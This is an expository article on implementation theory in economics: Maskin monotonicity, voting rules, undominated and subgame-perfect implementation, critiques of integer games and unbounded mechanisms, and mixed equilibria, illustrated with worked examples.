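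Voting rules are much harder to implement. Maskin, and separately Hurwicz and David Schmeidler, proved that if two voters may have any strict rankings, a rule that never picks an outcome both like less than some other can be implemented only if it is dictatorial. For any outcome a, one of the voters must be able to get a whatever message the other sends. Otherwise there would be a pair of messages from which neither voter could reach a by changing their own message. These messages would give some other outcome x, and they would be an equilibrium when both voters rank a first and x second, although both prefer a. It also can't be that one voter has this power over a and the other has it over a different outcome b, because there would be no equilibrium when each ranked the outcome they could get first. So the same voter can get any outcome, and is the dictator.

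### Why voting rules fail

With three or more voters, the difficulty is monotonicity itself. Consider plurality rule, under which the candidate with the most first places wins. Seven voters have these rankings:

| Voters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p, q, r | p, q, r |
| 2 | q, r, p | q, r, p |
| 2 | r, q, p | q, r, p |

Before the change, candidate p wins with three first places to two for each of the others. Afterwards, q wins by four to three. But p has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity requires p to keep winning. The Borda count and other well-known voting rules also violate monotonicity.

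If voters may have any strict rankings and at least three candidates can win, a social choice function, which always names a single winner, can be implemented in Nash equilibrium only if it is dictatorial. To see why, suppose the function picks x under voter i's true ranking but would pick y if i had some other ranking, and i truly prefers y to x. Now consider a third ranking for i, with y first and x second. Compared with the true ranking, x has not fallen, since only y is above it and y was above it already. Compared with the other ranking, y has not fallen, since it is now first. Monotonicity would therefore require the function to pick both x and y under the third ranking, but it can pick only one. So no voter can gain by misreporting, which makes honesty a dominant strategy, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that there is a dictator.

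Allowing voters to be indifferent as well narrows the monotonic functions further, to those that always choose the same outcome. Suppose a function chose one outcome in one state and a different outcome in another. In a state where everyone ranks the two joint first, neither has fallen in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity would require the function to choose both, but it can choose only one.

A designer can avoid these results by using a rule that can permit more than one outcome. One such rule rejects an outcome only if some other outcome is better for everybody. This rule is monotonic, and the canonical mechanism implements it when there are at least three participants. But it leaves a great deal undecided, because it does not choose among the outcomes it permits.

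The results also depend on a wide range of possible preferences. The three-person example with outcomes a to e has a single right outcome in each state and no dictator, but it has only two states. Preferences are usually restricted in economic problems too, since people want more goods and more money, but monotonicity can still rule out sensible goals. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) gives the example of a bridge that is worth building because each household would pay up to 1 for it and it costs less than the number of households. If one household's willingness to pay then rises to 100, building the bridge with the old contributions has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so monotonicity requires the contributions to stay the same. A designer who relies on Nash equilibrium therefore cannot charge people according to how much they value the bridge.

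### Excluding dominated messages

Monotonicity is necessary because a best reply remains a best reply when its outcome rises in the sender's ranking. But the same change in preferences can make that reply dominated by another of the sender's messages. If people never send dominated messages, the designer only has to consider *undominated Nash equilibria*, in which nobody sends a dominated message.

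Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, show the effect with a small example that they take from Matthew Jackson and Sanjay Srivastava. Two participants, Row and Column, face three options. Their rankings, from best to worst, are these:

| | State θ | State θ′ |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y |
| Column | X, Y, Z | X, Z, Y |

The designer wants X in θ and Z in θ′. This goal is not monotonic, since X has fallen in nobody's ranking, so no mechanism reaches it in Nash equilibrium. But consider this one:

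| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X | X |
| **Bottom** | Y | Z |

In θ the only equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives X. In θ′ there are two equilibria. Bottom and Right give Z, as the designer wants, while Top and Left still give X. But Right dominates Left in θ′, because the two columns give the same result if Row picks Top, and Column prefers Z to Y if Row picks Bottom. If Column avoids dominated messages, only the equilibrium that gives Z remains.

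Palfrey and Srivastava (1991) proved that, with at least three participants and no veto power, a designer can implement a rule in undominated Nash equilibrium under a very weak condition. If an outcome is right in one state and wrong in another, somebody who is not indifferent among all the outcomes must rank some pair of them differently in the two states. The pair need not include any outcome that the designer wants. Maskin and Sjostrom comment that "almost anything" becomes implementable.

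The general proof still uses games with numbers. In Maskin and Sjostrom's version, each participant names an outcome, reports everybody's ranking, reports their own ranking a second time, and announces three whole numbers. If more than one participant departs from the consensus, a game similar to the modulo game applies. It sometimes makes a participant the winner, and sometimes gives a participant the better of two outcomes that their neighbours named. The designer judges which outcome is better using the participant's separate report of their own ranking if the participant announced a high number, and their ranking in the full list if the number was low.

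Honesty in the separate report is never worse than lying and is sometimes better. A participant who lies about their own ranking in the full list therefore wants the designer to use the separate report as often as possible, and can always make that more likely by announcing a higher number. Since there is no highest number, every message containing the lie is dominated by another with the same lie and a higher number, which leaves only honest messages.

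For economies with goods to divide, Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava (1994) and Sjöström (1994) found mechanisms that use neither an integer game nor a modulo game. Abreu and Matsushima also avoid integer games, using small fines to implement goals that are not monotonic.

### Playing the mechanism in stages

A designer can also ask participants to move one after another. The usual prediction for such a mechanism is *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which participants' plans are best replies to one another from every point onwards, including points that play never reaches. This rules out equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out.

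Row and Column's mechanism works in stages too. Row can take X at once or let Column choose between Y and Z. In θ, Column would choose Y, so Row takes X. In θ′, Column would choose Z, so Row lets Column choose. The bad equilibrium required Column to threaten to choose Y in θ′, and Row has no reason to believe that threat.

When payments are possible, staged mechanisms can reach more useful goals. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, analyse an example by Oliver Hart and John Moore. A buyer and a seller both know whether a good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, but a court cannot find out. The goal is for the good to sell for what it is worth to the buyer. This goal is not monotonic, because buying at 10 is no less attractive when the good is worth 14, yet the price should then be 14. The mechanism works as follows.

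1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer pays 14 and the game ends.
2. After "low", the seller can accept 10, which ends the game, or challenge the announcement.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If the buyer does so, the seller receives the 6 and also the fine.
4. If the buyer refuses, the seller pays a fine of 9 as well, and a lottery gives the good to either of them with equal probability.

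A buyer who has already paid the fine compares v − 6 with v/2, where v is the value of the good, so buying is better if v is above 12. If the good is worth 14, a challenged buyer buys it, and the seller gets 6 + 9 = 15 instead of 10. The seller therefore challenges a false "low", and the buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1 instead of the 0 that honesty gives. If the good is worth 10, a challenged buyer refuses, and the seller loses 9. The seller therefore doesn't challenge a true "low", and honesty is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

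Moore and Repullo showed that this method works for any social choice function when participants can trade utility for money and their utilities are bounded. Each participant's preferences need to be known to only one other participant, who can issue the challenge. It is then possible to charge households for a bridge according to their willingness to pay.

Without money the designer needs a longer argument. Suppose x is right in θ and wrong in θ′. Moore and Repullo showed that there must be a chain of outcomes that starts at x and ends with a preference reversal, a pair of outcomes that somebody ranks differently in the two states. At each earlier step, some participant finds the next outcome no better than the current one in θ. So nobody gains by starting along the chain in θ, but in θ′ the reversal at its end can give someone a reason to start. Maskin monotonicity is the special case in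 which the reversal involves x itself. In an economy with money or another divisible private good, the designer never needs more than three stages.

Moore and Repullo's general mechanism for three or more participants relies heavily on integer games. The first stage resembles the canonical mechanism, and every later stage has its own integer game. They wrote that they presented such mechanisms to show "what is possible, not what is realistic".

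*Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) presents a more recent and far simpler staged mechanism. One person sets a price for each option, and the prices must add up to zero. The other person picks an option and pays its price to the first. Suppose the chooser values a park at 10 and a pool at 4, while the price-setter values them at 2 and 5. The price-setter's best prices are 3 for the park and −3 for the pool, which leave the chooser with 7 either way. The price-setter gets 2 + 3 = 5 from the park and 5 − 3 = 2 from the pool, and so wants the chooser to pick the park, which also has the higher total value. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium, the chooser picks an option with the highest total value.

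If the chooser's value for the park rises to 14, the park's price rises to 5, even though buying it at 3 has not fallen in anyone's ranking. So the mechanism achieves a non-monotonic goal with two participants and no integer game.

Some goals cannot be implemented under any of these equilibrium concepts. Messages can reveal how people rank outcomes, including lotteries and payments, but not how much happiness one person gets compared with another. A mechanism therefore cannot implement a rule that maximises the sum of people's happiness if the rule requires different outcomes in two states but each person ranks outcomes the same way in both.

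### What happens when participants are slightly unsure

Excluding dominated messages and empty threats works only if people are certain of the state. In the example with Row and Column, suppose the state is θ′ but Column thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it is θ. Right no longer dominates Left, because if Row were to pick Bottom in θ and Top in θ′, Column would do better with Left, which would give Y instead of Z in θ and still give X in θ′. Top and Left then becomes an undominated equilibrium in θ′, and the designer may get X instead of Z. The same is true if the chance is one in a million.

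The buyer and seller face a different problem in Aghion and colleagues' model, where each receives a signal of the good's value that is almost always right, and the buyer's signal is far more accurate than the seller's. If the buyer reported honestly in equilibrium, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would conclude that their own signal was wrong. For example, if high and low values are equally likely and the error parameter is 0.01 in one of the paper's error patterns, the seller would be about 99.5 per cent sure that the value was low. The seller would expect a challenged buyer to refuse the good, and so wouldn't challenge. But then a buyer with a high signal could say "low" and pay 10 instead of 14. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, however small the errors are, and even if the players randomise, no sequence of equilibria approaches it as the errors vanish.

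With another pattern of errors, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would infer that the seller had seen a low signal, conclude that the good was worth 10, and refuse it. The seller knows this and so has no reason to challenge.

These examples illustrate two general theorems. Chung and Ely proved that only monotonic social choice functions can be implemented in undominated Nash equilibrium if every equilibrium must stay close to the right outcome when participants have small doubts about the state. Aghion and colleagues proved a corresponding result for mechanisms played in stages, building on *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, a preliminary paper by two of the coauthors, Kunimoto and Tercieux (2009). Both proofs start from Maskin's argument.

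1. Suppose the goal is not monotonic. Then some outcome x is right in θ and wrong in θ′, although it falls in nobody's ranking. If a mechanism works under certainty, some list of messages or plans m gives x and is a Nash equilibrium in both states.
2. The mechanism must therefore rely on the stricter equilibrium concept to exclude m in θ′. That concept can do so only because somebody who is sure of θ′ would avoid a dominated message or would not carry out a threat.
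3. A slight doubt removes this reason. A message that was dominated in θ′ may be worth sending if the state could be θ. In a staged mechanism, a move that nobody expected can turn a tiny doubt into near certainty, and a participant who now believes the state is θ may carry out the threat after all.
4. So m can survive in θ′ and give the wrong outcome, no matter how small the doubt is.

The proof for undominated equilibrium requires that a person who is indifferent between two outcomes in one state is indifferent between them in every state. This holds if people care only about their own share and always have a strict preference about it. The theorem on stages assumes finitely many states and messages, but Aghion and colleagues extend it to countably infinite sets of messages under further assumptions, because general proofs often use integer games. The messages themselves do not affect anyone's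 payoff in either theorem, so the results do not depend on anyone liking to tell the truth or to lie.

Monotonic goals withstand small doubts much better. If each participant would strictly lose by deviating from honesty, honesty remains an equilibrium when doubts are small enough. In a finite mechanism, small doubts also cannot create equilibria whose outcomes are far from the equilibrium outcomes under certainty. Under slightly stronger conditions than Maskin's, Chung and Ely built a mechanism for three or more participants that withstands small doubts. It contains an integer game, but the winner can choose only from a finite list of outcomes.

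### Which doubts should a designer worry about?

The theorems require a mechanism to work under every kind of small doubt, including doubt about one's own preferences. Chung and Ely point out that this may be too strict. If people are unsure only about each other's preferences, every message that was dominated under certainty stays dominated. For example, Left would remain a bad choice for Column in θ′ if Column were certain of preferring Z to Y. People who trade ordinary goods probably know their own tastes.

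Contracts, however, can involve enough doubt about preferences for the theorem to apply. Chung and Ely consider an employer whose future profit depends on an employee's effort. The employee may know slightly more than the employer about that effort, and hence about how much money the employer will have. If the employer's attitude to risk depends on wealth, the employee then knows something about the employer's preferences that the employer doesn't.

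*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a 2016 Bank of England working paper, argues in reply to Aghion and colleagues that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and it considers only uncertainty consistent with this assumption. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself restore honesty in the buyer-seller mechanism. There, the buyer already knows more about the good's value, and honesty fails because the seller trusts the buyer's information.

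Another response is to consider fewer equilibria. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) requires good outcomes only in equilibria that could be approximated by the behaviour of people who choose nearly best replies. The designer must still cope with many different patterns of information.

*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (2021) considers doubts that arise because learning the state is costly for participants. If the designer can put an upper limit on the cost, a finite mechanism robustly implements any social choice function, whether or not it is monotonic. If the probabilities of the states satisfy an additional condition, as almost all probability distributions do, the result also holds for arbitrarily large costs.

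## Why do critics object to integer games?

Integer games have a poor reputation among economists who study implementation. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux call them "unappealing for well-known reasons" and refer readers to Matthew Jackson's *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992). Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, reports much criticism of integer games as unnatural. The critics accept that Maskin's theorem is true, but they doubt that a proof that relies on an integer game helps much in predicting what people would do if a designer used the mechanism.

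### A contest without an equilibrium

The integer game has no pure equilibrium unless everyone has the same favourite outcome. If people played it, each would name a number and one of them would win, but Nash equilibrium in pure strategies does not predict who.

The proof of Maskin's theorem uses this lack of an equilibrium to exclude bad outcomes. That is correct, but it is a weak basis for predicting behaviour, because people can disagree even if no equilibrium involves disagreement. In the three-person example, participants who disagree in state t might get c, e or b, depending on who names the highest number. The theorem excludes c and e only by assuming that the participants are in equilibrium, which in this example means they have already agreed.

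Maskin and Sjostrom accept the general point behind this objection, that a designer can't pick whichever theory of behaviour makes the mechanism work, because the theory has to suit the mechanism and its setting. They add that this requirement is hard to make mathematically precise.

A participant in the contest may also have no best reply. Someone who knows what the others will send does have one, since it is enough to beat the highest number by one, but the participants send their messages simultaneously. Suppose a participant who wins ties thinks that the highest rival number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Naming 1 then wins half the time, naming 2 wins three-quarters of the time, and naming 10 wins 1,023 times out of 1,024. Whatever number the participant considers, the next one is better. Going above 10 would barely improve the chance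 of winning, so this is hardly a practical problem for one person with a fixed forecast. But the rivals can reason in the same way, and then the forecast is wrong.

This criticism does not apply to the lone-dissenter rule, because a whistle-blower gains by challenging a false consensus without any contest over numbers. It applies only partly to the modulo game, which is finite, so a participant always has a best reply, even when unsure what the others will send. But when participants' favourite outcomes differ, the modulo game has only mixed equilibria, which Maskin's theorem does not cover.

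### Endless chains of better messages

Jackson tested this method of proof by seeing what else it could prove under an assumption about behaviour that is weaker than Nash equilibrium. Each participant knows their own preferences, but need not know anyone else's, and avoids dominated messages. A mechanism implements a rule in *undominated strategies* if the outcomes that can occur when everyone behaves this way are exactly those the rule prescribes. The messages need not be best replies to each other, so a designer must account for many more combinations of messages than under Nash equilibrium.

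Jackson proved that, if preferences satisfy a mild condition, a designer can implement any social choice rule, even though implementing anything should be hard under such a weak assumption.

Jackson gives an example that shows how strange this result is. Sen (2021) sets it out as a table in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms*. There are two participants and two outcomes, which we can call tea and coffee. Participant 2 always prefers tea. Participant 1 may prefer either, and the designer wants to give participant 1 whichever they like less. If the designer asked participant 1 for their preference and acted on the answer, lying would be participant 1's dominant strategy.

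In the table below, participant 1 picks a row and participant 2 picks a column. T stands for tea and C for coffee.

| | R | S1 | S2 | S3 | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A0** | C | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| **A1** | C | T | T | T | C | C | C |
| **A2** | C | C | T | T | C | C | C |
| **B0** | T | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **B1** | T | T | T | T | T | C | C |
| **B2** | T | T | T | T | T | T | C |

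The A and B rows and the S and U columns continue forever in the same pattern. For example, A3 gives coffee against S1 and S2 and tea from S3 onwards, and B3 gives tea against U1, U2 and U3 and coffee from U4 onwards.

Suppose participant 1 prefers tea. A0 dominates all the other A messages, because it gives tea wherever they do and also against every U message. The B messages form an endless chain:

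- B1 dominates B0, because it also gives tea against U1 and every S message.
- B2 dominates B1, because it also gives tea against U2.
- B3 dominates B2, because it also gives tea against U3, and so on for ever.

So every B message is dominated, and participant 1 is left with A0. No message dominates A0, because for each B message there is some U message against which it gives coffee and A0 gives tea.

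If participant 1 prefers coffee, the reverse happens and only B0 is left. B0 dominates the other B messages, while A1 dominates A0, A2 dominates A1, and so on. In both cases, participant 2 is left with only R. S2 dominates S1, S3 dominates S2, and so on, and S1 dominates every U message. Nothing dominates R, because only R gives tea against B0.

The designer therefore gets what they want. If participant 1 prefers tea, they send A0, participant 2 sends R, and the outcome is coffee. If participant 1 prefers coffee, they send B0, and the outcome is tea.

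The prediction is that a tea drinker will send A0 and get coffee, because for each B message there is another that is slightly better. But participant 2 always sends R, and against R every B message gives tea. A tea drinker who worked this out could send any B message and get tea, so the predicted messages are not a Nash equilibrium.

Maskin and Sjostrom suggest that explaining a mechanism to the participants, for instance by pointing out that a message is dominated, may be an important part of the design. The explanation would be useless here, because the designer could truthfully tell a tea drinker that B8 is better than B7, but would then have to say that B9 is better than B8.

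The result also depends on the chain never ending. If B10 were the last B message, nothing would dominate it for a tea drinker, who could then send it and get tea. Jackson calls constructions of this kind "tail-chasing" and says they are common in implementation theory proofs.

### What is left when the chains must end

Jackson's remedy is to require that mechanisms be *bounded*, meaning that every dominated message is dominated by some undominated message. Some infinite mechanisms are bounded, and all finite ones are, because a player who keeps switching to a message that dominates the current one must eventually reach an undominated message.

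Sen's slides give a short argument for how much boundedness restricts the designer. Suppose a bounded mechanism implements a rule in undominated strategies, and the rule selects x in some state. Then some list of undominated messages gives x. Now suppose only participant i's preferences change.

1. If i's message is still undominated, x can still occur, so it must still be right.
2. If i's message is now dominated, some undominated message dominates it. If i switches to that message, the outcome is one that i, with the new preferences, likes at least as much as x. It can occur in the new state, so it must be right there.

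In both cases the new state has a right outcome that i likes at least as much as x. Jackson calls this condition *strategy-resistance*. For a social choice function, which selects one outcome per state, it means that no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. Honesty is then a dominant strategy when the designer simply asks for preferences, and economists call such a function *strategy-proof*.

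The tea-and-coffee rule fails this test. Tea is right when participant 1 prefers coffee, so when participant 1 prefers tea, some right outcome would have to be at least as good for them as tea. But the only right outcome in that case is coffee, which they like less.

Requiring mechanisms to be bounded severely restricts which voting rules a designer can implement. Mechanisms with endless chains of dominated strategies can implement every social choice function in undominated strategies, but bounded mechanisms can implement only dictatorial ones wherever the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

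Maskin's theorem is much less vulnerable to this objection, because monotonicity is necessary for Nash implementation under any mechanism. Even an integer game could not implement the tea-and-coffee rule in Nash equilibrium, because the rule violates monotonicity. The rule selects coffee when both participants prefer tea. If participant 1 comes to prefer coffee, coffee has not fallen in either participant's ranking, but the rule no longer selects it.

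The theorem does not depend on an unlimited range of integers either. The usual canonical mechanism is unbounded, since asking for your favourite outcome with the number 2 dominates asking for it with the number 1, 3 dominates 2, and so on. But if there are finitely many states and outcomes, the version with a modulo game is finite and therefore bounded. For this reason, Serrano says the infinite set of messages is "not a great concern".

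The objection is more serious for Palfrey and Srivastava's theorem on undominated Nash equilibrium. Their general proof rules out lies with an endless chain like that of the B messages. The conclusion that almost anything is implementable is therefore doubtful unless a bounded mechanism can support it, as one can in economies with goods to divide.

### What bounded mechanisms can do

A designer who accepts more than one outcome in a state has more freedom, because strategy-resistance then requires only that some right outcome be good enough for each participant. Sen gives an auction example from work with Saptarshi Mukherjee and Nozomu Muto. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding a dominant strategy. Suppose the seller would also accept the winner paying their full value. If two bidders value the item at 10 and 7 and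 the reserve price is low, the winner would then pay either 7 or 10. A finite mechanism can implement this pair of outcomes in undominated strategies. The seller never does worse than in the second-price auction and may do better, but can't predict which price will result.

Li and Dworczak (2023) also find that a designer can gain by giving up simple mechanisms, no matter how participants resolve their confusion about how to play.

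Some of these mechanisms include a modulo game, but use it differently. In one that Sen describes, the modulo game picks a participant, and the outcome is the favourite in that participant's reported ranking. Naming a false favourite is dominated, because the report matters only if its sender is picked. The designer accepts anybody's favourite as right, so it doesn't matter to the designer who is picked or which numbers the participants choose. Nobody has to predict the result of the modulo game, and the designer doesn't rely on it to exclude anything. Jackson's objection therefore doesn't apply to every contest over numbers.

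Compromises, meaning efficient outcomes that are nobody's favourite, are harder to implement. Tilman Börgers asked in 1991 whether a designer could implement them. To make lying about preferences dominated, the mechanism seems to need a message that gets each participant their true favourite. But that message may also dominate the messages that lead to a compromise, in which case the compromise never occurs.

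*Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms* (Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues, 2019) proves that a bounded mechanism can implement the *Pareto correspondence*, the rule that permits an outcome unless some other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Sen explains that participants have some messages that lead to compromises and others that lead to their favourite outcomes. In certain situations a compromise message does strictly better, so the messages that lead to favourites don't dominate the compromise ones.

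Strategy-resistance is necessary but not sufficient for implementation by a bounded mechanism. Shinji Ohseto showed in 1994 that the rule permitting every plurality winner is strategy-resistant, yet no bounded mechanism implements it in general. In *Implementation in undominated strategies with partially honest agents*, Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers (2017) found a necessary and sufficient condition by assuming that people prefer a more sincere message whenever a less sincere one would not get them a better outcome. Their mechanism starts with a modulo game. Whenever an undominated message can lead to a wrong outcome, they add a message that dominates it, and if the new message causes a problem, they add another. This process can go on forever, like Jackson's chain, but the slight preference for honesty makes the resulting mechanism bounded.

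Even finite mechanisms can be unmanageable. When honesty is a dominant strategy, a participant needs only one message for each preference they might have, and the designer can delete the rest. This simplification fails with undominated strategies, because deleting a message that nobody sends can make another participant's dominated message undominated.

Carroll (2014), in *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation*, proved that a finite mechanism may need arbitrarily many messages, even with two participants who each have only two possible rankings. For any number M, there is such a case in which a finite mechanism can implement the designer's goal, but every finite mechanism that does so needs at least M messages for each participant.

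Carroll's mechanism arranges each participant's messages in a ring. Under one of the participant's two rankings, every even-numbered message dominates the odd-numbered message before it. Under the other, every odd-numbered message dominates the even-numbered one before it, and message 1 dominates the last message. A participant with the first ranking is therefore left with the even messages, and one with the second ranking with the odd messages. In Jackson's example the designer could use infinite chains, but with finitely many messages the chains must close into rings, and Carroll chose the rankings so that a short ring is impossible.

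The construction requires many outcomes. When M is 10, it needs 400, and the mechanism gives each participant 20 messages. Carroll accepts that auctions and other settings with more structure may allow simpler solutions. But the theorem shows that no general method can reduce these mechanisms to one message per preference.

### Long messages and a dangerous prize

The canonical mechanism may also be impractical for reasons that have little to do with equilibrium. Each participant reports everybody's preferences, which Maskin and Sjostrom admit could be expensive and slow. They contrast this with Hurwicz's original 1960 mechanism, in which people simply proposed trades.

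Shorter messages are often possible. Besides Saijo's shortened reports, Maskin and Sjostrom cite a method due to Williams, which takes any procedure that would find the right outcome if everyone followed it honestly and builds a mechanism for Nash implementation around it. If the procedure encodes information efficiently, so does the mechanism. The theorem therefore does not depend on the enormous messages used in its simplest proof.

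The prize is harder to defend, because whoever wins the integer game can choose any outcome, including one the designer would never want. In the three-person example, participant 3 could impose e, which gives the other two nothing. In an economy with goods to divide, the winner could ask for everything. When participants start from a truthful consensus, the lone-dissenter rule handles one mistaken message, but two can trigger the integer game. A public authority that adopted these rules would have to promise to carry out whatever the winner chose.

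Participants might also refuse to accept the outcome. Maskin and Sjostrom note that some of the most general mechanisms rely on the threat of very bad outcomes, such as the destruction of useful goods, to deter unwanted behavior. If the participants would all agree to replace a bad outcome with a better one, the threat may not deter them, and the mechanism may fail. Maskin and John Moore studied this problem of *renegotiation* and found that it can make implementation much harder, especially with two participants.

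The general results still seem to hold in economic settings with three or more participants. The three-person example also holds if participants replace an outcome whenever all three prefer another. In state t, participant 1 likes c best and has no reason to trade it away, so they still gain by challenging a false report of s. In state s, all three prefer a to c, so if participant 1 challenged a true report by asking for c, they would end up with a again and gain nothing.

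Renegotiation can thus be a mathematical obstacle. Participants might also make mistakes, or an authority might not hand over such a prize. These risks are good reasons not to use the canonical mechanism in practice, but they do not invalidate Maskin's theorem, which concerns only what happens in equilibrium.

### The defence

The canonical mechanism was not designed for practical use. Maskin and Sjostrom say that their survey is about which social choice rules a designer can implement. They write that the mechanisms "are not intended to be 'realistic'" and that in applications one would look for much simpler ones. Serrano similarly calls integer games "just a method of proof".

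The objections to integer games apply to only half of the theory. They do not affect Maskin's proof that monotonicity is necessary, which contains no integer game and applies to every mechanism. The proof implies that a designer cannot implement plurality rule in Nash equilibrium, or charge households for a bridge according to what it is worth to them. A designer who learns this can stop looking for a cleverer mechanism or choose a different goal.

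The positive half, which says when implementation is possible, is less secure. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux point out that the proofs for general environments had relied on integer games or tail-chasing. Someone who rejects those devices and the modulo game can conclude only that a rule meeting Maskin's conditions *might* be implementable by an acceptable mechanism, and has to look for such a mechanism to find out.

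Economists have found mechanisms without integer games for many particular cases. Maskin's two-by-two table for the energy authority is one example. Serrano cites mechanisms by Hurwicz, David Schmeidler, Mark Walker and others that produce the outcomes of a competitive market, or the corresponding outcomes for public goods. *Price & Choose* describes its mechanism as "natural and bounded" and contrasts it with integer games. The mechanism's budget balances even if participants make mistakes, whereas Hal Varian's earlier compensation mechanisms, which deal with harms such as pollution that one party causes another, balance the budget only in equilibrium.

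These successes answer the practical objection for the problems they cover, but each solution was devised separately, and Maskin's theorem does not guarantee that other problems will have simple solutions.

"Nice" mechanisms, meaning finite and direct ones, have been harder to find when participants have private information about the state. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* still lists implementation by such mechanisms under incomplete information as a main unsolved problem. Carroll cites an example by Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen that rules out a general solution with finite mechanisms. It has two participants, two possible types for each, and two outcomes, but only an infinite mechanism can fully implement the designer's goal. Their mechanism uses an endless chain of messages to remove the unwanted equilibria.

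## What happens when participants randomise?

The modulo game has no pure equilibrium when the participants' favourites differ, and the proof of Maskin's theorem uses that fact to rule out disagreement. But John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players can randomise, so the modulo game must have a mixed one. In the three-person example, this equilibrium is easy to find and usually gives the wrong outcome.

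### A draw for the prize

Suppose the state is t, where the right outcome is b. Participants 1, 2 and 3 ask for their favourites, which are c, b and e, and each picks the number 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Each then wins with probability 1/3, so the expected payoffs are:

- participant 1: (6 + 2 + 0)/3 = 8/3
- participant 2: (1 + 6 + 0)/3 = 7/3
- participant 3: (0 + 2 + 6)/3 = 8/3

Nobody gains by picking their number differently. Whatever participant 1 announces, participant 2's random number makes every remainder equally likely. *Mechanisms that Play a Game, not Toss a Coin* (2023) proves in general that if one player picks uniformly at random, the result is uniformly random whatever the others do. Asking for a different outcome doesn't help either, because it only makes winning less valuable. Participant 1 or 3 could instead copy participant 2's report of state t and outcome b. The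 other would then be the lone dissenter, the designer would refuse their request, and the outcome would be b. But b gives participants 1 and 3 only 2 each, which is less than 8/3.

So this is an equilibrium, and the outcome is wrong two times in three. It's enough for two participants to randomise. If participants 1 and 2 do, participant 3 can always announce the same number and nothing changes.

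Participants 1 and 3 also prefer the draw to the truthful equilibrium, in which they get 2 each. Only participant 2 loses, getting 7/3 instead of 6, so it is hard to argue that the participants would naturally settle on the truth. *Börgers’s Open Question Resolved* (2025) still lists "problematic mixed equilibria" among the prominent criticisms of these games.

With unlimited numbers, the draw is not an equilibrium. Whatever lotteries the three participants use to choose their numbers, their chances of winning add up to one, so at least one of them wins at most a third of the time. That participant could name a number so high that the others almost never reach it, and get their favourite outcome almost every time. The endless supply of better numbers that critics dislike therefore rules out the mixed equilibrium, and a designer who switches to the modulo game to avoid that supply brings the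 mixed equilibrium back.

### Mixing across the other rules

Participants can also randomise between joining a consensus, dissenting from it and entering the contest. The usual proof assumes that anyone unhappy with a disagreement will ask for their favourite and name a high number. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that doing so may leave someone worse off if they don't know whether the others will disagree.

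A participant might value outcomes x, y and z at 10, 8 and 0. Half the time, the others disagree and a high number wins. The other half, they agree on a false state in which z is the right outcome and this participant would rank x first, z second and y last. The designer would then grant a request for y but refuse one for x.

| Request | If the others disagree | If the others agree on z | Average payoff |
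|---|---|---|---|
| x | x, worth 10 | z, worth 0 | 5 |
| y | y, worth 8 | y, worth 8 | 8 |

The participant asks for y, even though x was available whenever the others disagreed. The proof relies on the inference that a disagreement can be part of an equilibrium only if at most one participant is not getting their favourite. That inference fails here, and y might be a wrong outcome.

The three-person example happens to avoid this difficulty. Whenever the designer would refuse a participant's favourite, nothing on that participant's menu is better than the consensus outcome, so the participant loses nothing by asking for the favourite. With unlimited numbers, the truthful equilibrium is therefore the only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

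For the general case, Maskin changed the mechanism so that participants can make conditional requests. Besides a state, an outcome and a positive whole number, each participant submits a list that states, for every consensus the others might form, what they would choose from the menu that goes with it. The rules become:

1. If all participants but one agree on a state and a right outcome with the number 1, and the remaining participant also names 1, the consensus outcome results.
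2. If the remaining participant names a higher number, they get what their list requests for that consensus.
3. In every other case, whoever named the highest number gets the outcome they named.

The participant in the table can now request y if the others agree on z, and x otherwise, for an average of 9. Because nobody has to give up one opportunity to take another, each participant in any equilibrium must be getting the best outcome available to them against whatever messages the others turn out to send. The original proof then works for mixed equilibria too, and truthful reporting remains a pure equilibrium.

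This repair relies on participants being able to announce arbitrarily high numbers. If a rival's lottery has no highest number, a participant can't be certain of winning, but Maskin and Sjostrom note that a probability as close to one as desired is enough. In the modulo game, the winning number depends on what the others announce, so no number is a safe choice against a lottery.

Suppose there are at least three participants, and the designer may use lotteries as outcomes and offer infinitely many messages. Xiong (2022), in *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms*, shows that any social choice function that can be implemented when only pure equilibria count can then also be implemented when mixed equilibria, in which participants randomise, count too.

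### A goal that defeats every finite mechanism

With finitely many messages the answer is different. Jackson proved this in 1992 with an example that has two participants, four outcomes and two states. The participants' rankings, from best to worst, are:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | w, x, then y and z equally | w, x, then y and z equally |
| Participant 2 | w, x, z, y | x, w, then y and z equally |

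The designer wants w in state 1 and y in state 2. This goal is monotonic, with participant 2 as the whistle-blower in both directions. In participant 2's ranking, w falls below x when the state changes from 1 to 2, and y falls below z when it changes from 2 to 1.

Jackson gave a finite mechanism that implements the goal in pure equilibria. Participant 1 picks a row and participant 2 picks a column:

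| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | y | z | z |
| **Middle** | z | w | x |
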